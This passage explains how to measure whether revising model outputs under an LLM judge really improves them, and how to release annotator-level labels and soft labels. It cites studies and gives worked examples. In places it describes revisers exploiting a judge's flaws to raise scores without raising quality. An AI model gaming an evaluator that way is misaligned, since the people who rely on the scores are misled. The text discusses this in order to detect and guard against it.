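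A more controlled experiment found no large effect of this kind. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had a model revise 40 machine-learning research proposals over six rounds, using an LLM judge's feedback. When the judge rescored the proposals with new random seeds, it rated the final versions 0.30 standard deviations higher than the originals. Zhang and Yang also made generic revisions of 20 proposals, without the judge's feedback. Judges from another model family rated the feedback-guided versions 0.06 standard deviations higher than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

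Zhang and Yang conclude that the gain was real and that no sizeable part of it was specific to the judge, although they could rule out only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. Their result also suggests that the judge's comments added little beyond generic revision. Every evaluator was a language model, so a shared preference for polished prose would look like a real gain.

The two cases differ in how hard the system optimised. Zhang and Yang's judge kept no memory between calls and their reviser made mild changes, while Wahi's rewriting model could keep any trick that worked and apply it to every case. A pipeline that makes a few independent revisions per output is closer to Zhang and Yang's setup, but also tuning the revision prompt to raise the pass rate brings it closer to Wahi's.

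### A counselling dataset in Bangla

For *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) collected 625 accounts of personal distress in Bangla from Facebook groups, a television advice programme and a student questionnaire. Two clinical psychologists wrote the replies to 188 accounts, and three language models wrote the other 437. A good measurement of the gain from revision would matter a great deal for this dataset.

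A fourth model, Grok 4, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, cultural fit, clarity and safety. The pipeline used the average of these scores, which can hide a low safety score. Replies that averaged 4 or more passed. Trained annotators, supervised by the psychologists, edited replies that averaged from 2.5 to just below 4, and the model wrote new replies to replace those below 2.5. Grok 4 then scored the edited replies again, and those that reached 4 entered the dataset.

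| Model that wrote the reply | Replies needing revision | Revised replies that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 32.3% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8% | 89.8% |

Regression to the mean probably can't explain pass rates this high. In the earlier example, where half of the variance was noise, it would have caused only a third of the failed outputs to pass in one round. The editors must have changed something that Grok 4 scores higher. But Grok 4 also chose the replies for revision and decided when they passed, so the pass rate can't measure how much better they became for a person in distress.

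One of the published examples looks like a real improvement. A woman wrote that her family had pressed her into marriage and that she had lost her studies and her sense of who she was. The draft advised her to think less about the past and more about what she could do now. The edited reply told her that sadness and anger were natural in her situation and that she shouldn't blame herself. The score rose from 3.0 for the draft to 4.7 for the edited reply.

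The revised reply is also more than twice as long as the draft, and some LLM judges score longer replies higher. Grok 4's score for the other published revision, a reply about loneliness, rose from 3.3 to 4.9. Replies that the psychologists wrote from scratch averaged about 4.6 in both categories, so Grok 4 scored the two edited drafts above typical expert work. The editing may have been excellent, or Grok 4 may give high scores for features that psychologists consider less important, and two chosen examples aren't enough to tell which.

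Psychologists also rated the models' replies on the same four criteria without seeing Grok 4's scores. Faria and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly. The correlation was 0.71 overall, but lowest in the two categories where revision was most frequent for all three models.

| Category | Agreement with psychologists | Replies needing revision, by model | Replies rated |
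|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | 0.57 | 35–41% | 28 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.59 | 32–38% | 105 |
| Loneliness | 0.75 | 24–27% | 32 |

If the judge and the psychologists have the same average and spread, a reply that the judge scores one point below average should be about 0.57 points below average for the psychologists on self-destruction and 0.75 points below on sexual abuse. The judge's own error therefore accounts for more of a low score on self-destruction, where a mistake could do the most harm. The 0.57 is a rough estimate, because a sample of 28 is compatible with anything from about 0.25 to 0.78; the figure for sexual abuse is firmer. Faria and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend expert oversight for high-risk cases.

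They don't say whether the psychologists rated the drafts or the revised replies. If it was the revised replies, the study doesn't show how well Grok 4 agreed with psychologists on the drafts, which is the agreement that matters for choosing what to revise. They also report no blind comparison of the drafts and revised replies.

The best reason to trust the dataset is the work people put into it. The psychologists supervised the editing and also reviewed replies that had passed the first time, so Grok 4's approval wasn't the only safeguard. The editors removed blunt or clinical language and added ways of coping that suit life in Bangladesh. Experiments by Tao and colleagues also give some reason to credit human editing, because people changed answers less often than models did, but a larger share of people's changes helped. The revisions probably improved the replies, but nobody has measured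 by how much.

### How to measure the gain

In medicine, the standard protection against regression to the mean is an equivalent comparison group. Without one, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains, it is easy to mistake the effect for the result of a programme. Text is easier to study than patients are, because the original still exists after the treatment and evaluators can score both versions. A good measurement has five parts:

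1. Choose some of the failed outputs at random, leave them unrevised, and have the selecting judge score them again alongside the revised ones.
2. Have fresh evaluators score both groups, without any earlier scores (which can bias a judge, as Kapetanovic and colleagues found).
3. Show other fresh evaluators pairs of original and revised texts in random order, and ask which is better and whether either contains an error that the other lacks.
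4. Check a random sample of the outputs that passed the first time.
5. Measure both versions against something other than an evaluator's overall opinion, such as a source document, a program or a list of definite requirements.

If the judge always gives the same text the same score, outputs in the unrevised group should be replaced with neutral paraphrases, checked for changes in meaning, so that their wording-related error is redrawn too. If the judge is noisy, scoring every output twice at the start is an alternative that takes less work. The team selects outputs on the first score and uses the second as the baseline for measuring the gain. For trials of pain relief, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends taking repeated measurements before treatment and sorting participants into similar groups before assigning them at random. In a text dataset,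 those groups might be topics or score ranges.

The judge must also stay the same. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 scored a set of research proposals about 0.33 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. A team that updated its judge between the first and second scores could see a gain as large as the one from six rounds of revision. Scoring the unrevised group at the same time as the revised one would expose the effect of the change in judge.

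Comparing versions blind prevents a judge from favoring the later one just because it is later. In *MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, scores rose from one round to the next, and the developers suspected that the judge was scoring reports higher because they came from later rounds. They had an LLM compare earlier and later versions without being told which was which, and it still preferred the later ones. However, an LLM's preference for longer or more detailed reports could still explain part of the result.

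People who know the subject should judge whether a revision introduced new errors. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) reports that 26 people rated a model's rewrites of software requirements above the originals on readability and three other qualities. They also reported seven cases in which the rewrite had introduced an error, which a simple preference vote would not have recorded. Experienced participants found six of the seven.

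About 200 pairs are enough to detect a 60% preference for the revised version four times out of five, and about 30 are enough for a 75% preference. Faria and colleagues' dataset contains roughly 140 revised replies, so psychologists could compare each one with its original. Only around ten of those replies concern self-destruction, too few for useful statistics, so they should discuss each of those pairs instead.

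A random check of accepted outputs can catch faults that the judge counted as strengths. In one of Wahi's examples, a judge praised error handling as defensive although it silently discarded every error. The check also gives a fairer estimate of average quality, because the first scores of accepted outputs are too high.

The team should keep the items for its final measurement out of the revision process. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that repeatedly chose the best-scoring instructions for a model. Comparing the first and last instructions on 64 separate items gave a more accurate estimate of the gain than the loop's own scores. This held even when a loop that had chosen its instructions on only 16 items was compared with one that had used 64. In a similar test by Wahi with 100 contract cases, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that the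 system used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 it had kept aside. That is encouraging, but each of the 19 cases accounts for more than five points. And if the same flawed judge scores both sets, a trick that exploits its flaws can raise both scores.

### What an outside criterion can reveal

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) show why the fifth part matters. They had a model revise 1,080 answers to instructions. The instructions contained 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as a minimum length. They measured the result with that program rather than with the judge that had given the feedback.

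| What the reviser received | Change in requirements met (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only an instruction to revise | +2.5 |
| Comments from a judge that had not seen the task | −14.5 |
| Comments from a judge that had seen the task | +3.8 |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | +5.9 |

With only an instruction to revise, the model fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With comments from the judge that hadn't seen the task, it fixed almost as many, 90, but broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported more than half of those 331 as unmet. The others broke as side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 answers, three rounds of revision using these comments reduced the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%.

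The first row of the table is a useful comparison for any pipeline. A team that compared revised answers only with the originals would credit the informed judge's comments with a gain of 3.8 points, although the reviser gained 2.5 of those points without any comments. On the smaller subset, the reviser did slightly better without comments. To learn whether its feedback is worth collecting, the team needs a third group whose reviser gets no comments, only a request to improve the text.

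Few datasets have requirements that a program can check so completely. In counselling data, a psychologist could check whether a reply to someone thinking about self-harm encourages them to seek help, and whether it avoids giving a diagnosis, as the models' instructions required. These checks don't cover everything that makes a reply good, but they are harder to pass with warmer phrasing alone.

### Separating the true gain from the re-rating gain

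Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs and sends back 300 with an average score of 3.4. The team revises 200 of them, chosen at random, and leaves the other 100 unchanged. The same judge, whose scores vary from run to run, then scores all 300 again. New evaluators, who don't know which outputs the team revised, also score all 300.

| | First score | Same judge, second score | Fresh evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
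| 200 revised outputs | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 unchanged outputs | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The pipeline recorded a gain of 0.9. Unchanged outputs rose by 0.3 simply from being rated again, which leaves 0.6 from revision according to the selecting judge. Fresh evaluators rated the revised outputs 0.4 higher than the unchanged ones. The remaining 0.2 may reflect changes that appeal only to the selecting judge. The best estimate of the true gain is therefore 0.4, less than half of what the pipeline recorded.

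Fresh evaluators have to score unchanged outputs as well as revised ones. If they had scored only the revised outputs, comparing their 4.1 with the original 3.4 would have given a gain of 0.7, which still includes the 0.3 from regression to the mean.

If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% margin of error on the 0.4 difference is about ±0.17. Revision almost certainly helped, but the 0.2 that seems specific to the selecting judge could be due to chance. The fresh evaluators might also share a bias with that judge, so the team should check a sample from each group against an outside criterion before treating the 0.4 as a gain in quality.

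The effect on the whole dataset is smaller still. If the team revises the other 100 outputs equally well, it will have improved 30% of the dataset by 0.4 points, which raises the average quality of all 1,000 outputs by 0.12 points.

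## Releasing revised data with its disagreements

To estimate how much revision improved a dataset, a team needs the original drafts and the first scores, but many teams publish only the final texts or labels. Someone who downloads such a dataset can't repeat the estimate or tell an answer that every evaluator approved on the first attempt from one that narrowly passed on the third. Publishing each item's history solves both problems, and most of that history is already in the pipeline's files.

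### What to keep for each item

Here is a complete record for the tenancy answer, with invented evaluators and scores.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | No. 412, "How can I leave my flat early?", with the tenancy contract |
| Original output | "You can leave after six months with one month's notice. Give notice in writing, and expect to pay rent until it runs out." |
| Author of the draft | Model D, version 2.1, prompt 14 |
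| First scores, before any discussion | E07: 4 ("The contract requires two months."); E12: 7 ("Clear but brief."); E15: 8 ("Covers everything.") |
| Rule and result | Mean 6.3, threshold 7: revise |
| Feedback to the reviser | From E07: "Clause 9 requires two months' notice. Correct the period and leave the rest alone." |
| Revision 1 | "You can leave after six months with two months' notice. Give notice in writing, and expect to pay rent until it runs out." |
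| Reviser | R03, a person, who used E07's feedback |
| Second scores, from fresh evaluators | E21: 9 ("Accurate."); E26: 8 ("Matches the contract."); E30: 5 ("Too curt for a worried tenant.") |
| Rule and result | Mean 7.3, threshold 7: accept |
| Remaining disagreement | E30 read the other reasons and kept the 5: different standards for tone |
| Final decision and reason | A02 accepted revision 1 because the notice period now matches clause 9 and the remaining dispute concerns only tone |
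| Guidelines | Version 3 |

Each evaluator keeps the same code throughout the dataset. The reason for the final decision lets a reader check that decision. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), for example, two raters scored 4,134 chatbot responses, discussed any pair of scores that differed by two points or more, and wrote down why they settled on the final score.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the public release of Wang and colleagues' data, comes close to this format. For each of 14,461 edits, it includes the original response, three pieces of feedback, the edited response and the editor's summary of the changes. But its published examples have no evaluator codes, so a user can't follow one person's judgments from item to item. The team also didn't record which feedback each editor had used, so it had a model infer this from the editors' summaries. Adding a field for this to the editing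 form would have been easier and probably more accurate.

Failed revisions are worth keeping too. NVIDIA had not expected to need the edits that ignored the feedback, but they proved useful for teaching a model to follow feedback. The release includes 3,274 of them, each paired with a better edit of the same response.

### What a later user can do with the record

A user can apply a different rule to the same scores. The first scores in the sample record have a median of 7, so a pipeline that selected by the median would have accepted the draft with the wrong notice period. Someone who wants a threshold of 8 can see that the revised answer fails it, and someone who distrusts the reviser can go back to the draft. (The scores can't show how a revision would have turned out for an output that nobody revised.)

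A user can also look for people who were regularly outvoted, but only if the release is detailed enough. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail: a single label, the distribution of labels, each person's labels under an anonymous code, and those labels with information about the person's background.

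Suppose five people label 100 comments from a gaming forum. Three call every comment insulting, and the two who play games call every comment harmless. The single label for every comment is "insulting." The distribution is always 60–40, but it would be the same if different people dissented on each comment. Readers need the annotator codes to see that the same two people were outvoted every time. If the dissenters varied at random, any given pair would be in the minority on about 10 of the 100 comments.

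Prabhakaran and colleagues found such patterns in real data. In a dataset of emotions in text, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority's labels for disgust. Some may have been careless, and kappa, like alpha, can be low for rare labels, so a third of the annotators didn't necessarily hold a minority view. In a sentiment dataset, the average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

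*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that majority votes typically favour a Western, white and male perspective. The sentiment figures alone support only the weaker claim that a majority vote can represent some groups slightly less well than others. Nobody could have checked either claim without the individual labels.

### ConspirED: a decision and the labels behind it

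Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) built *ConspirED*, a dataset of excerpts from conspiracy articles. Two annotators read 59 articles and labeled passages that showed any of six traits of conspiratorial thinking. These traits include "nefarious intent" (the assumption that the supposed conspirators have evil motives) and "overriding suspicion" (an extreme distrust of official accounts). The annotators gave a reason for each label, and one of the researchers then reviewed all the labels. The researcher kept those on which the annotators agreed, and changed labels where they disagreed or where a reason showed that an annotator had misunderstood a trait. The final dataset has 1,974 excerpts.

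Bates and colleagues released the adjudicated labels as the main version, along with each annotator's labels from before the review. They included the earlier labels because the traits overlap, so careful readers can reasonably choose different ones. They kept a single main version because some users, such as content moderators deciding whether to remove a post, need one answer. Users can also apply their own rule to the individual labels. A cautious moderator might act only on traits that both annotators marked, while a researcher collecting possible examples might accept a mark from either.

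The choice of adjudicator probably affected the final labels. A second researcher relabelled 31 excerpts without seeing the first researcher's decisions, and agreement between their labels was low, with an alpha of 0.52. When the task was to find every trait, the annotators' labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against the adjudicated ones. The best language model in the main test scored about 0.43, which seems less poor when compared with the annotators' score than with a perfect 1.

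However, the earlier labels are not fully independent, because the annotators met every week to resolve disagreements and could change their labels at any time. The released labels therefore probably show less disagreement than if the annotators had worked alone. A team that holds such meetings should save a copy of the labels before each meeting. With only two annotators, the share who saw a trait in a passage can also only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

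### How papers describe human evaluation

Most researchers publish much less about their evaluators. Mei and colleagues screened 9,172 papers from major language-technology conferences from 2023 to 2025, using a set of language models to pick out 1,891 that had people evaluate long generated texts. They then read 284 such papers from 2024 and 2025 and checked each for 20 details that would help someone repeat the evaluation.

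| Detail | Share of papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts evaluated | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
| Guidelines for evaluators | 52% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| How the team handled disagreement | 30% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |

The median paper gave 7 of the 20 details. Mei and colleagues think most studies should give 15 or 16, but only five papers gave more than 13.

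Of the 284 papers, 202 include no account of how the team handled disagreement. Among the other 82 papers, 31 used a majority vote, 20 an average and 14 a consensus process. After any of these methods, a reader can recover the original answers only if the team publishes them separately.

The survey counted any mention of a detail, however brief, so adequate descriptions must be rarer than the table suggests. But some of the 202 teams may have had only one evaluator per text, and so no disagreements to handle. The survey also covered only the papers, and some teams may have released more in their data files.

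Individual scores are easier to interpret when users know where they came from. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends documenting how a team selected its annotators, how many items each one labelled, and whether it filtered any annotators out. The *HelpSteer 3* team, for example, left out feedback from outliers, and a user who didn't know this would overestimate how much people agree.

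### Training and testing on soft labels

A *soft label* is the full distribution of evaluators' answers, kept in place of a single label. Suppose ten evaluators judge two remarks. Nine of them call the first remark offensive, and six call the second offensive. Two models estimate the share of people who would call each remark offensive:

| | Evaluators | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First remark | 90% | 85% | 95% |
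| Second remark | 60% | 55% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the majority label | | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance from the evaluators | | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both models put "offensive" above 50% each time, so both match the majority on both remarks. The last row uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences for every label. For Model B on the second remark, the difference is 0.35 for "offensive" and 0.35 for "not offensive", or 0.70 in total. Its distance on the first remark is 0.10, so its average is 0.40. Model A predicts the split on the second remark much better, but both models have the same accuracy on the majority label.

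Soft labels also change what a model learns. Training usually minimises a penalty called cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that appears in the data. If the label for the second remark is "offensive", the penalty is 0.05 when the model gives that answer a probability of 95% and 0.51 when it gives 60%, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the penalty is 1.23 at 95% and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at 60%, so training pushes the model towards the evaluators' split.

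That minimum of 0.67 makes cross-entropy awkward for testing, because even a perfect estimate is penalised whenever people disagree. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition replaced it with distances that are zero for a perfect match. For rating scales, it used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. If everyone gives a 4, an estimate of 5 then scores better than an estimate of 1.

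*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 teams and four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each person's label. Lower scores are better, and each score is comparable only with the baseline beside it, which always predicts the most common distribution or label.

| Dataset | People who labelled it | Distribution: best system | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best system | Individuals: baseline |
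|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The best systems beat the baseline on every dataset, but by very different margins. On the irony dataset, the best estimate of the share of people who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. The gains were largest on the last two datasets, where the same four people had labelled every item and also written reasons that the leading systems used. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the labels of someone new.

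The top three systems all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), whose system came second, found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this method produced competitive soft labels. It requires a dataset that includes the individual labels, not just their distributions.

### Cost and privacy

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that documentation takes time, especially when a team is changing its models quickly, but they show that one paragraph can cover most of the details about a human evaluation. Saving existing scores takes almost no effort. Collecting extra ratings is expensive, but a team doesn't need more ratings to release the ones it has.

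Privacy is a more serious problem, because background information can identify people in small groups. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied had only one annotator with a non-binary gender identity, so anyone who knew that this person had taken part could find all their labels. Written reasons can also reveal personal details. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and adding background information only when a team can do so responsibly.

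Leaving out the background information may make little difference to how well a model predicts people's labels. The competition's overall winner, the system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), gained a lot from examples of each person's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographic information, though another team's smaller model did benefit from data on nationality and ethnicity. Without background information, however, a user can find people who were regularly outvoted but can't tell whether they belong to the same social group. A team could publish the anonymous labels and give researchers the background data under a separate agreement.

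### Mistakes preserved as opinions

A soft label can weight a mistake the same as a considered view. Chew and colleagues imagine an annotator who labels the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. If a dataset combined the "false" label with one correct label, the soft label would be 50–50 on a matter of fact.

For its dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, the competition used VariErr as it was before the annotators reviewed their reasons. It therefore rewarded systems for predicting some labels that the annotators later rejected.

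Teams should keep withdrawn labels in the record, mark them as withdrawn, and leave them out of the soft label. A question with a checkable answer should keep a single label, however the evaluators voted. When a team hasn't established why evaluators disagreed, it should describe the distribution as a record of answers, not a range of valid opinions.

### Too few evaluators

Small panels give unreliable estimates of how opinions are distributed in a population. Suppose 60% of a population would call a remark offensive, and a model estimates exactly 60%. The distance between the model's estimate and the population's view is zero, but the team can only measure the distance from the panel's answers, which may not be zero.

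| Evaluators per item | Average distance for a perfect estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.08 |

The irony dataset had about five labels per item, so some of the best system's score of 0.42 probably came from the small panels rather than the system's errors. Averaging over many items still allows a fair comparison between models, but a soft label from three people is weak evidence about any one item.

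Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied how many ratings such comparisons need. They simulated two models with data from 123 people who all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. One model matched the human ratings, and the other had 30% of its ratings changed at random. Some measures that used the full distribution of ratings could separate the models with 1,000 ratings, whereas accuracy on the majority label needed 5,000. But the 1,000 ratings consisted of 100 ratings for each of only 10 conversations, and 10 conversations are too few to represent a varied dataset.

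Their simulation shows another use for evaluator codes. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis accounted for the same people rating many conversations, and 0.019 when it didn't. Without the codes, a user couldn't make this adjustment and would think the evidence was stronger than it was.

Pandita and colleagues cite earlier work on five datasets in which 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to capture the distribution of human answers, provided that each item had more than ten. A team that has the budget for only three ratings on most items could therefore collect a dozen on each of about 80 randomly chosen ones. For the rest, it should publish counts such as "2 of 3", because "67%" would suggest more precision than three ratings can give.
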